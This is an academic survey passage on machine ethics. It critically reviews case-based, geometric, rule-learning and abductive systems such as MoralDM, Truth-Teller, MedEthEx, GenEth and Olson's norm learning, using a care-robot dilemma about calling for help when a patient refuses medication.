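Dehghani and colleagues at Northwestern University built MoralDM to reproduce the answers people give to moral dilemmas. Its rules deal with what psychologists call sacred or protected values, which people refuse to trade against other goods. If no such value is involved, the program picks the option with the best outcome. If one is, and the outcomes do not differ greatly in scale, it picks the option that does not violate the value, so in the famine case it does not redirect the convoy.

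Besides its rules, MoralDM has an analogy component that compares the new dilemma with every solved one. The component accepts a candidate inference only if the similarity score passes a threshold and the outcomes in the two cases compare in roughly the same way. It chooses the option with the most supporting cases and breaks ties by average similarity. If only the rules or only the analogy component produces an answer, MoralDM uses that answer, and if the two disagree, it follows the rules.

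MoralDM gave the majority's answer in eleven of twelve dilemmas from an earlier psychological study. It did so in eight using only its rules and in eleven using only analogy. The rules failed on a dilemma about Israeli settlements because the program lacked the information that Israelis might hold the land sacred. The analogy component could still answer such cases by comparing them with others, such as one in which a nature preserve was the sacred value.

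Another experiment tested the analogy component by itself on eight dilemmas, using every possible library of one to seven solved cases. Larger libraries produced more correct answers and fewer failures to answer. But the share of wrong answers did not fall, staying between 18 and 25 per cent, which is a drawback for a machine that acts on its answers.

"Correct" here means what most participants in the original studies chose, so these results support MoralDM as a model of human judgment. They don't show whether the majority was right, and majorities differ between groups. Dehghani (2009), in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, followed up with experiments among Iranian and American participants on how analogy governs people's use of their culture's moral stories.

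### Finding a case and merging cases

MoralDM compared each new case with every stored one, which was manageable with a dozen cases but would not be with as many as a person gathers in a lifetime. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, replaced this method with a two-stage retrieval program called MAC/FAC. The first stage is quick and crude. It summarises each case as a list of numbers and compares the new case's list with all the others. At most three cases reach the second stage, where the Structure-Mapping Engine compares them with the new one in detail.

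The crude stage reproduces a human weakness. Psychologists have found that people mostly recall old cases that resemble the new one on the surface, though the cases they find useful to reason from are those that share its structure. Someone who hears about a bomb in a restaurant will recall another story about a bomb in a restaurant, even if only a story about a runaway trolley has the same moral structure.

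To remedy this, Blass and Forbus merged similar cases with a program called SAGE. When given a new solved case, SAGE retrieves the most similar stored item. If the similarity passes a threshold, it combines the two into a generalisation, and otherwise it stores the new case separately. A generalisation replaces particular people and objects with abstract placeholders, and gives each fact a probability equal to the share of merged cases that contain it. If three merged cases all involve a rescue but only one involves a bomb, the rescue has probability 1 and the bomb 1/3. Later comparisons ignore facts whose probability is below a set cutoff, so incidental details drop out as cases accumulate, and the generalisation works rather like a rule, although nobody has written it as one.

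### The 2015 experiment

Blass and Forbus tested the combination on eight of Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas, which form four pairs like the two bomb cases. In each pair, double effect permits the action in one dilemma and forbids it in the other. Every dilemma therefore had three others with the same verdict and four with the opposite verdict that could mislead the program, including the other dilemma in its pair. They left out their other dilemmas because the right answer to all of them was to do nothing, so a program could have scored well by chance.

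For each dilemma, they trained the program on every subset of the other seven. They compared four methods: retrieval from generalisations, from individual cases, from both together, and an exhaustive search of all cases for the best match. Retrieval from generalisations performed exactly as well as the exhaustive search, and both were right every time when all seven other cases were available.

The accuracy of retrieval from individual cases rose to nearly 100 per cent with four training cases, then fell to 75 per cent with seven. In the supplement to *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus attribute the fall to the limits on retrieval. The program retrieved at most three cases, and could try only once more if it rejected them all. In a full library, four misleading cases could prevent it from retrieving the useful ones.

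The result supports generalisation as a way to avoid being misled by surface similarities, but the test was very narrow. It used eight dilemmas, all based on one principle, so it cannot show how well the method would work on a hospital's records. Blass and Forbus call the findings preliminary. A language program translated simplified English into logic, and the researchers edited the output by hand, for example to record that passengers die when a trolley hits their bus.

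Along with its verdict, each training case also included a justification that listed the morally relevant facts, such as whether the harm was the means of preventing something worse. Hand-written rules worked out the same kinds of facts for the new dilemma before any comparison began. As Blass and Forbus say, their system followed double effect without being given the principle explicitly, but the designers had already supplied the distinction on which the principle depends, and the program had to learn only which verdict went with it.

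Before accepting an analogy, the program checked whether any candidate inference contradicted a known fact about the new dilemma, and rejected the match if one did. In this experiment, the check meant that the program could give only the right answer or none, so its perfect scores measure how often it found a usable case. The same check would not protect a hospital robot from wrong answers, because a misleading precedent might not contradict anything in the robot's description of the patient.

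The supplement also discusses whose cases a machine should learn from. In one example, a self-driving car must either hit a child who has run into the road or go over a cliff with its passenger. Blass and Forbus argue that decent people could choose differently and that each car should follow its passenger's norms, with an exception for criminals and psychopaths. Comparing cases by similarity cannot settle that dispute, because two libraries with different verdicts will produce different nearest cases. The Northwestern group has since turned to learning norms.

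### Comparing the reasons in two cases

Twenty years before that experiment, Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh built Truth-Teller, a program that compared cases by the reasons in them. Truth-Teller receives two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a comparison of them. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes the program, which was inspired by casuistry, the practice of resolving moral problems by comparing them with clear or previously settled cases.

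In one example, Victor is a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled, and he must decide whether to mention his inexperience. Terry coaches a children's baseball team, discovers that the star player is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to report it.

Truth-Teller first aligns the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a claim to a game played by the rules. The program's hierarchy of reasons classes both as fairness. It then qualifies each reason by the relationships and consequences involved. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case because clients place special trust in their lawyers. Finally, it selects the points worth making and turns them into prose. In this text, Victor has the stronger case for honesty in one respect and Terry has it in others,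 partly because Terry would set an example to children.

The program treats reason X as stronger than reason Y if the consequences that depend on X are more critical, or if X is ahead on at least one of four qualities (trust, duty, altruism and support from a principle) and behind on none. The second condition uses no numerical weights, so if X involves more trust and Y more duty, the program ranks neither above the other. The first condition does contain a judgment about importance, since a difference in how critical the consequences are overrides all four qualities. When the program compared Victor with a man whom a murderer asks for his ex-wife's address, it reported that the dilemmas were hard to compare because only one put a life at risk.

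McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade twenty of the program's comparisons as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. On a scale of 1 to 10, the comparisons averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. Two comparisons written by people, mixed in without labels, averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human one on all three measures. These results are weak evidence of how the program compares with people, because there were only two human texts and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's. Several graders complained that the program's comparisons never included hypothetical changes to a case. They also tended to doubt its more abstract matches. One questioned whether improving one's professional status and making money belong together as "producing benefit".

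Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas that someone has chosen for it, but does not resolve them. McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, searches for relevant material itself. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) notes that abstract professional principles are hard to apply by deduction because their wording rarely fixes which facts fall under them. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts of the case. In SIROCCO, these links partially define the principle by its instances, and the program uses them to predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new problem. It did better than both a version of itself without the links and a program that searched the full text.

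These comparisons show that experts' explanations help a machine find precedents. They do not test whether the machine could decide a case, which SIROCCO leaves to people. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation at Drexel University, continues this approach with ProEthica, a system that uses large language models to extract the roles, obligations, actions and order of events from professional ethics cases. This removes much of the hand encoding that earlier systems needed, although designers still choose the categories that the models fill in.

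### Peterson's geometric method

The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a more literal measure of moral similarity in the 2017 book *The Ethics of Technology*. Peterson treats each case as a point in a space, where a shorter distance means greater moral similarity. Some points are paradigm cases, which each clearly fall under one principle. A new case falls under the principle whose paradigm is nearest, so the paradigms divide the space into regions, one around each. Mathematicians call this division a Voronoi tessellation.

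Peterson uses five principles for technology, concerning costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Shea (2019), in a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, explains that people can identify a principle's paradigm case in two ways. They may have direct grounds for regarding a case as typical of the principle, as Peterson does with China's internet censorship and the autonomy principle. Or they can start with several cases to which the principle clearly applies and calculate the centre of the group.

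The method first selects a principle, which then determines the verdict. Ideally, only one principle applies and the others get no weight. Suppose case 1 is the paradigm for preventing harm and case 2 the paradigm for respecting patients' wishes. By the plain count of features, B falls under preventing harm, so the refusal and the promise no longer matter. Peterson allows for overlapping regions, because a principle can have several paradigms. In these regions, an action may be right to some degree and wrong to some degree, and the agent may choose at random as long as each principle gets due weight, though a hospital might struggle to explain a random choice to a patient's family.

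To find the distances, Peterson asks people to rate how morally similar pairs of cases are. Shrader-Frechette, in a 2017 review of *The Ethics of Technology*, objects that the question is incoherent until someone specifies in what respect to compare the cases. One person may be thinking of catastrophic consequences and another of fairness, and averaging their ratings would then combine answers to different questions. The objection goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Lokhorst (2018), in the review *Martin Peterson*, repeats it and adds that four or six principles would divide the space just as well as five.

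Peterson replies that people may be unable to compare cases accurately along dimensions chosen in advance. Researchers can instead collect ratings of overall similarity and look for the dimensions afterwards, using a statistical technique called multidimensional scaling. It places the cases so that the distances between them fit the ratings as closely as possible.

Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, tested whether the ratings have a common structure. They had 475 engineering students compare every pair among ten cases, two for each of the five principles. The averaged ratings were highly reliable, and the two cases for each principle ended up close together. Random answers would not have produced this pattern, so the students' ideas of moral similarity had something in common. But the researchers had picked the cases as clear examples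 of the principles. Case B is difficult because it lies between two clear examples, and agreement about clear examples does not imply agreement about the cases between them.

The problem of weights arises again in the same study. One analysis fits each student's ratings by stretching or compressing the dimensions of the shared space, which gives each student a personal set of weights. Two students can therefore agree on where a case lies along every dimension and still disagree about which paradigm is nearest.

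Other evidence gives less support to the idea that people share paradigms. Shea reports that only 41 per cent of the professional philosophers in Peterson's own study applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson treats as its paradigm. Shrader-Frechette argues that the case descriptions, of one or two hundred words each, steered people towards particular principles by leaving out other considerations. The climate description did not mention that poor countries have emitted least and will suffer most. Including this might have led more people to choose fairness. Shea also finds that the method does not remove the weighing of competing considerations it was meant to replace, because people who weigh them differently disagree about which paradigm is closest.

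### What could justify one set of weights?

Even when all weights are set to 1, the result depends on how designers divide up the facts. Suppose they record the promise of privacy as three features: the patient asked for privacy, the robot agreed, and the patient has not released it from the promise. If all three were also true in case 2, B now differs from case 1 in three features and from case 2 in two. The robot does not call, which is the same result as recording the promise as one feature with weight 3.

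The two decided cases cannot determine the weights either. Each lies at distance 0 from itself, so any positive weights reproduce both verdicts. Hiding one case and predicting its verdict from the other would not help, because the two verdicts differ and the prediction would be wrong whatever the weights.

Precedent can at least rule out some weights. If confusion has weight 3 and everything else has weight 1, then case A, which adds confusion to the facts of case 1, lies at distance 3 from case 1 and 2 from case 2, so the robot does not call. This is absurd, because confusion is meant to be a reason for calling, and the reason model requires the robot to call in A. The error arises because the distance counts every difference, whichever side it favours.

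Designers could correct this by counting only differences that weaken the old verdict. Extra confusion does not weaken the verdict in case 1, so A is at distance 0 from it and the robot calls. In B, the promise weakens the verdict of case 1, so the distance to that case is *w*(*p*). The missed dose weakens the verdict of case 2, so the distance there is *w*(*h*). The absence of confusion is not counted because it strengthens the verdict of case 2. If the weights are equal, the two cases tie. Otherwise the verdict depends on whether the promise or the missed dose matters more, which is the moral question the robot needed to answer.

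People's ratings of how similar the cases are may not be independent of their moral verdicts. A nurse who already believes that the promise should prevail in B is likely to say that B resembles case 2, and the robot would then be inferring her verdict from her rating. This might still be useful if ratings of easy cases could predict verdicts in hard ones. To test this, designers would need many more decided cases, including some they had not used to set the weights.

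## Learning principles and weights from many cases

A program can take many cases on which competent judges agree and look for a principle or a set of weights that reproduces their verdicts. With the right one, a robot could decide cases that nobody has considered. But a set of verdicts usually fits more than one principle.

### Counting verdicts

Enumerative induction is simple when all the observed instances agree. When only *k* of *n* observed things of one kind have some property, the reasoner needs a probability for the next one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied one in the eighteenth century with his rule of succession:

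P(the next one has the property) = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose nurses have reviewed ten patients who missed a dose and judged in nine cases that the robot should call. For the next such patient, the rule gives (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83. This is below the observed 0.9 because there are only ten cases. With 90 such verdicts out of 100, the rule gives about 0.89, and with no cases at all it gives 1/2.

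Laplace's rule assumes that each case is like an independent draw from an urn with a fixed but unknown proportion θ of "call" verdicts, and that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first draw. The probability of a particular sequence of *n* verdicts, *k* of them "call", is θ^*k*(1 − θ)^(*n*−*k*), and averaging θ with these probabilities as weights gives the formula. But patients differ in morally relevant ways, and treating their cases as draws from one urn assumes that these differences can be ignored.

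The rule gives conflicting answers in case B. Suppose the nurses have also reviewed ten patients who refused and had been promised privacy, and judged in nine cases that the robot should not call. The patient in B has missed a dose, refused and been promised privacy, and so belongs to both groups. The rule gives a probability of 0.83 for "call" based on one group and 0.83 for "do not call" based on the other. The nurses could count only patients with all three features, but they have reviewed none yet, so the rule returns 1/2.

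Counting how often a consideration prevails also fails to measure how much it matters. If nine of ten refusals concerned an extra pillow and the nurses respected only those nine, refusals prevailed in 90 per cent of cases. The single verdict in case 1 is evidence of whether a refusal outweighs a missed dose, but the 90 per cent figure is not.

Sorting cases into narrower groups doesn't solve the problem, because there would be too many groups. Fifty considerations, each present or absent, can combine in more than a thousand trillion ways. A program that learns from a few hundred cases has to represent the considerations separately, so that it can use a verdict on one combination to help judge others.

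### Inductive logic programming

One method for learning principles from cases is inductive logic programming, which learns rules in a logical language. The program receives background knowledge and sets of positive and negative examples. It searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. People can read the resulting rules, and the method can work with far fewer examples than statistical learning usually needs.

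Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, use a customer-service chatbot to illustrate the search for a rule. A trainer enters a sales claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, notes that no evidence supports it, and labels it unethical. The program's first rule classes every answer as unethical. The next example is an acceptable answer backed by evidence, so the program narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence.

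The trainer then labels as unethical the claim that customers will become fat without the product. This claim plays on customers' emotions and spreads a false belief, and the program can't yet determine which of these features made it wrong. An acceptable answer that plays on emotions without spreading a false belief rules out the emotional appeal, so the program adds a rule against spreading false beliefs. Negative examples like this one matter most here because they show which features are harmless. Dyoub and colleagues made up this small set of examples and left a trial in real conversations for later.

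### Duties by degree in MedEthEx

Michael and Susan Anderson applied inductive logic programming to considerations that conflict and come in degrees. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

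Three duties are relevant to the choice: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. The program then subtracts one action's scores from the other's, since only the differences matter.

In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although the infection will probably be fatal without it. Trying again scores +2 for preventing harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2, the last because the decision is fully autonomous. The ethicists' verdict is to accept, and subtracting the scores for trying again gives −4, −4 and +3. The same subtraction for all four training cases, always taking the approved action minus the other, gives these differences:

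| Refused treatment and ground for refusing | Approved action | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic; religious belief | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief of viral symptoms; false rumour about safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy; patient denies having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Surgery on a disfiguring growth; depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

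Anderson and colleagues had the program look for thresholds because the simpler method, a weighted sum with a fixed weight for each duty, cannot fit both the antibiotic and the chemotherapy cases. Let *N*, *G* and *A*, all zero or more, be the weights of preventing harm, doing good and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3*A* > 4(*N* + *G*), so autonomy must weigh more than the other two duties together. The chemotherapy case requires 2*A* < 2(*N* + *G*), so it must weigh less.

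The program treats each row of the table as a positive example. The same row with its signs reversed is a negative example, because it would mean preferring the rejected action. The program found a principle that covers all four positive examples and none of the negative ones. According to this principle, one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds for the differences:

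- autonomy is at least 3;
- preventing harm is at least −1, doing good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- preventing harm is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- doing good is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

The antibiotic case meets the first condition, and the chemotherapy case meets the third. In ordinary language, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of good. The scoring scheme allows 18 cases of this dilemma, and the principle learned from four of them determines the answer in the other 14.

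The thresholds also apply to cases outside the training set, where the program's answers are partly guesses. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the program only assumes that a region without known negative examples contains none. They also note that other sets of thresholds would cover the same training cases.

Ethicists make much of the moral judgment when they score the cases, before the program learns anything. Suppose another ethicist thinks the religious patient's upbringing left little room for choice, and scores the autonomy of accepting as +1 instead of +2. Trying again then differs from accepting by +4, +4 and −2, which meets the third condition. This one-point change would reverse MedEthEx's advice to the health worker, from accepting to trying again, in a case where the patient may die.

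### GenEth and its test

The Andersons' later program, GenEth, builds its list of duties in conversation with an ethicist as the cases come in, so it does not need one in advance. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) demonstrate the program on the question of when a car should take control from its driver.

GenEth starts with every threshold at its lowest possible value, so the principle counts any action as preferable to any other. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver in control. The two options differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, so GenEth raises the autonomy threshold just enough that the principle no longer prefers taking over. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. Taking over fails the new autonomy threshold, so GenEth adds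 an alternative condition under which an action is also preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane.

GenEth also detects contradictions. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, it prompts the ethicist for a feature that distinguishes them or for a finer scale. Canavotto's repair of the reason model lets a hospital keep two nurses' conflicting decisions about a missed dose and a refusal. GenEth would instead prompt for a difference in the second patient's case, for example, whether the missed dose was only a vitamin. If there was no difference, the ethicist has to retract one of the verdicts.

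From six driving cases, GenEth produced a principle with five alternative conditions. Under one, an action is preferable if it is better at staying in lane; under another, if it is better at preventing imminent harm to people. These conditions conflict when a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian and the car could take control and steer back. The principle then ranks each action above the other, because taking control is better for staying in lane and leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm. The method guarantees consistency only on the training cases. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, which will work here if someone adds the pedestrian case before the car encounters it on the road.

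Five ethicists answered 28 questions in a test of GenEth's principles. The questions came from four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or about 88 per cent. The majority never disagreed with the program.

That result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 instances, or about 85 per cent, with individual rates between 75 and 89 per cent. Also, 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, for which the program reproduces its teachers' verdicts by design. Agreement on these shows that other ethicists share the teachers' views, but only the remaining questions test the principle on new cases. The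 ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the domain closest to the care robot's problem.

The Andersons have used such a principle to control an eldercare robot. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) lists six actions for it: charging its battery, reminding the patient about medication, engaging a patient who has been still for a long time, warning that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer, and returning to wait for a task. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medication or ignored a warning. A decision tree, built from the project ethicist's examples, uses these facts to score every action on seven duties. The robot then sorts the actions with the principle and performs the top one.

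This robot can warn the patient first, so it does not have to choose suddenly between respecting a refusal and calling someone. But the designers provided that option, and no learning program would have found it from cases where the only choices were "call" and "do not call".

### Weights that facts can change

Alcaraz and colleagues return to numerical weights but let facts change them, which removes the difficulty with the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases. The cancer patient's false belief could be an attenuator that makes the refusal weigh less, while the religious patient's refusal keeps its full weight.

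They explain their model with a story about cake. Your mother gave you a piece and made you promise to eat it. She is now on a video call, and your hungry niece is sitting next to you. You would both enjoy the cake, but your niece stole a toy from another child earlier today. You can either eat the cake or give it to her.

The promise and your own pleasure are reasons for eating it, with a weight of 2 each. Your niece's hunger is a reason for giving it to her, with weight 3, and so is her pleasure, with weight 2. The theft is a reason against giving it to her, with weight 3. The total for each option is the weight of the reasons for it minus the weight of the reasons against it:

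eat: 2 + 2 = 4; give: 3 + 2 − 3 = 2.

So far, you should eat the cake. The story then adds two facts. Your niece sincerely regrets the theft, which is an attenuator with weight 2 and reduces the theft from 3 to 1. Your mother sees how hungry she looks and releases you from your promise. This is an undercutter, so the promise now weighs nothing:

eat: 0 + 2 = 2; give: 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

Now you should give the cake away. Both facts are needed to reverse the verdict. With the release alone, the totals are 2 and 2, and with the regret alone they are 4 and 4. In the model, a tie means you may do either.

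The model also has amplifiers, and amplifiers and attenuators can have modifiers of their own. Alcaraz and colleagues tried four formulas for combining them. The simplest adds amplifiers to a reason's weight and subtracts attenuators, while another multiplies and divides. These two formulas give the same result for the theft, since 3 − 2 and 3 / (1 + 2) both equal 1.

In the story, the philosophers chose the weights. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, instead finds them from decided cases. The algorithm keeps a population of ten candidate lists, each containing a weight from 0 to 5 for every consideration, and every weight starts at 2.5. Each list earns one point for every training case in which it yields exactly the right set of permissible actions. Lists with high scores are more likely to survive. The algorithm replaces some of the others with offspring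 that combine the first part of one list with the second part of another, then changes a random weight to a random value. It repeats this for a hundred generations and keeps the best list.

The researchers trained the algorithm on 200 cases and checked its predictions on 300 others. With 50 considerations, it predicted about 90 per cent of the new cases correctly. With 100 considerations, accuracy was still above 80 per cent, although the 200 training cases were a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

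A computer generated a random network of reasons and modifiers, assigned weights, used them to calculate the right answers to these cases, and then hid the weights. No person had judged any of the cases, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can predict the verdicts of a morality that consists of weighted reasons, but not whether human morality has that form.

The researchers also gave the algorithm the network's structure, which specified which facts were reasons for which action and which facts modified which reasons. This helped a lot. When they skipped the learning and gave every consideration a weight of 2.5, they still got between 62 and 73 per cent of the cases right, depending on the formula. Learning the weights added roughly 22 to 28 percentage points for the same formulas, somewhat less than the 30 to 40 that Alcaraz and colleagues mention.

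Someone would have to supply this structure for the care robot, and the two decided cases fit more than one. Confusion could be a reason for calling, as in the original example, or an attenuator of the refusal. The robot would not call in case 2 under either structure. But if a patient is confused and refuses, and nothing else is at stake, the robot may have to call if confusion is a reason. If confusion is an attenuator, it should not call, because nothing favours calling and even a much weakened refusal is enough to rule it out. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest asking experts for the structure, and state that their system is not ready for real use.

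Encouragingly, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even when the researchers replaced the right answer with a random one in up to 40 per cent of the training cases. By contrast, inductive logic programming, as GenEth uses it, can't work with contradictory data until someone removes the contradictions. However, random errors tend to cancel out, and the errors in a hospital's data may not. If most of its nurses give too little weight to refusals, the algorithm will learn to do the same, and testing it on other verdicts from those nurses won't reveal the problem.

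### Learning norms from what people say

So far, every verdict has counted as a reliable report of what its author thinks. Taylor Olson, a member of the Northwestern group that built MoralDM, drops that assumption in *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025). Olson asks how a machine could learn from the statements of a group's members what they believe is obligatory, optional or forbidden.

In Olson's example, a visitor to an imaginary town wants to know whether people there think they have to wear shoes in public. Karli, speaking freely in the library, says that they don't. Demarcus, whose boss is scolding him in a coffee shop, shouts at the visitor to put on shoes. The count is one opinion each way, so Laplace's rule gives 1/2. But the visitor has good reason to trust Karli's statement more, and might assign it a reliability of 0.9 and Demarcus's statement 0.3.

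Olson combines the statements using Dempster–Shafer theory, a theory of evidence that lets a reasoner leave some support uncommitted. Karli's statement puts 0.9 on "not obligatory" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Demarcus's puts 0.3 on "obligatory" and leaves 0.7 uncommitted. Multiplying them gives four products:

- 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for "not obligatory";
- 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for "obligatory";
- 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 uncommitted;
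- 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the contradictory possibility that both statements are reliable.

The visitor discards the contradiction and divides the remaining values by their sum, 0.73. This gives about 0.86 for "not obligatory", 0.04 for "obligatory" and 0.10 uncommitted. To decide whether to accept a norm, Olson averages its direct support and the support it would have if all the uncommitted part went to it. Here the average of 0.86 and 0.96 is 0.91, just above a threshold of 0.9 that Olson describes as arbitrary. If Karli's reliability had been 0.8, the average would have been 0.83 and the visitor would have accepted nothing.

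Olson argues against both counting and equal starting probabilities. Counting treats what people say as what they believe, although they may be lying or under pressure. Equal starting probabilities, which Laplace's rule also assumes, treat ignorance as knowledge that the odds are even. Laplace's rule gives 1/2 both with no evidence and after five verdicts each way. In Olson's system, a norm without evidence has a direct support of 0 and a possible support of 1, so the machine can distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

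It is harder to explain where the reliability figures come from. Olson proposes that listeners estimate how often they themselves would speak truthfully in the speaker's situation. A new machine has no experience of situations such as being scolded by a boss, so it has nothing to base such an estimate on. Olson acknowledges that this is a serious problem.

The system could help a hospital give less weight to what a nurse says in front of a strict supervisor. It would not help with case B, because a statement counts as evidence only about the behaviour and circumstances it describes. If nobody has said anything about patients with a missed dose, a refusal and a promise, the robot has no belief about them. A group's belief may also be wrong, so Olson has the machine check learned norms against fixed moral axioms before adopting them.

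### Different weights for the same verdicts

Suppose the care robot adds up the weights on each side and does what the heavier side favours. Both sets of weights in the table reproduce the verdicts in cases 1 and 2, so a perfect fit with those verdicts does not show that a set of weights is correct.

| Weights | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 3, *c* = 1, *r* = 1, *p* = 1 | 3 > 1: call | 1 < 2: do not call | 4 > 1: call | 3 > 2: call |
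| *h* = 2, *c* = 1, *r* = 1, *p* = 2 | 2 > 1: call | 1 < 3: do not call | 3 > 1: call | 2 < 3: do not call |

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several hypotheses fit the evidence but have different implications for other cases. Case 1 requires *h* > *r*, and case 2 requires *r* + *p* > *c*. This settles case A, because adding confusion to the missed dose can only strengthen the reason to call. But case B depends on whether *h* is greater than *r* + *p*, and neither verdict limits how large *p* may be compared with *h*. Having more nurses confirm the verdicts in cases 1 and 2 would not settle case B.

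The same problem arises for principles of the kind GenEth learns. One principle that fits both cases is to prefer whichever action better prevents harm from a missed dose and, if the actions are equal in that respect, to respect the refusal. Another is to keep the promise and, if there is no promise, to prevent the harm. In B, the robot calls under the first principle but not under the second.

A program will still return an answer, but something other than the verdicts will determine it. In the genetic algorithm of Alcaraz and colleagues, all weights start at 2.5, which produces a tie in case 1. Raising *h* to 4 breaks the tie and fits both cases. In B, the missed dose then weighs 4 against 5 for the refusal and the promise, so the robot does not call. If all the weights had started at 1, raising *h* to 4 would also have fitted both cases, but in B the missed dose would have weighed 4 against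 2, and the robot would have called. The difference comes from the starting weights, not from anything about the patients.

High accuracy in a test doesn't rule this out. The experiments scored the algorithm on its verdicts, not on whether it had recovered the hidden weights. Different weights can produce the same verdicts in most cases, and the remaining errors may be mostly in close conflicts such as B, where people would most want the machine's help.

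Some additional cases would settle B. If people decided that the robot should not call when a missed dose conflicts with the promise alone, *p* would have to exceed *h*, and adding the refusal could only strengthen the case against calling. If they decided that it should call, B would remain open, since a missed dose could outweigh the promise and the refusal separately but not together.

If the robot should call in B, people can establish this only by deciding B itself, because verdicts on other combinations of the same four facts cannot prove it. For any positive weights with *h* greater than *r* + *p*, lowering *h* to only slightly less than that sum reverses the verdict in B and leaves every other verdict the same. The missed dose still outweighs the refusal alone and the promise alone, and together with confusion it still outweighs both.

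## Abduction to the values that best explain a set of judgments

A new nurse who knew only the verdicts in cases 1 and 2 would probably ask what the people who reached them cared about. If those people put a patient's health above the patient's wishes, the nurse could apply that priority to situations they never discussed. A machine that did the same would be using abduction to infer values from verdicts.

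In most machine ethics programs that use abduction, the designers supply the values. Some of these programs abduce facts to explain a situation or another agent's conduct. Others abduce actions that would achieve a goal without breaking a moral limit. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) also uses "abduction" for the step from a value such as loyalty to a specific precept that would satisfy it.

### Abductive logic programs

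An abductive logic program has three parts:

- a set *P* of background rules of the form *H* ← *B*, meaning that *H* is true if *B* is true;
- a set *A* of abducibles, the hypotheses that the program may assume;
- a set *I* of integrity constraints, rules whose conclusion is "false", which forbid certain combinations.

An explanation of an observation or goal *G* is a set *S* of abducibles such that *P* and *S* together imply *G* and violate no constraint in *I*.

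Suppose the care robot greets a patient and gets no reply. Under its background rules, a patient will not reply if asleep, not wearing a hearing aid, or unconscious after a fall. Each hypothesis explains the silence. If the robot sees that the patient's eyes are open, a constraint rules out sleep, and two explanations remain. The definition does not favour either, so the program needs a further rule, such as preferring the likelier explanation or acting on the more dangerous one.

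The same method can explain what other people have done. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a jury that must decide whether someone deliberately shoved a man off a footbridge. With no witnesses, the jury knows only that the man died on the track and that the accused was on the bridge. The abducibles are the two possible verdicts. The probability of a deliberate shove depends on whether the accused was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery, and the program abduces "guilty" only if that probability meets a standard of 0.95. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) reviews psychologists' related models of how people infer beliefs and desires from actions.

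A robot could use such inferences to work out whether a patient's refusal comes from confusion, but they would not establish how much the refusal should count.

### Choosing actions in trolley cases

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya also use abduction to choose actions. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009), they programmed six dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone takes an action that kills one. The abducibles are the available actions, and the moral rule is the principle of double effect.

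In the bystander case, Hank can throw a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing. In the footbridge case, Ian can stop the trolley by shoving a heavy man in front of it. The program handles both cases in three steps.

First, it generates a scenario for each action and applies the background rules to find the consequences. If Hank watches, five people die. If he throws the switch, the trolley turns and kills the man on the side track, and the five survive.

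Second, it discards every scenario that breaks a constraint against intentional killing. Shoving the man breaks the constraint because his body is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas throwing Hank's switch doesn't break it because the five would survive even if the side track were empty.

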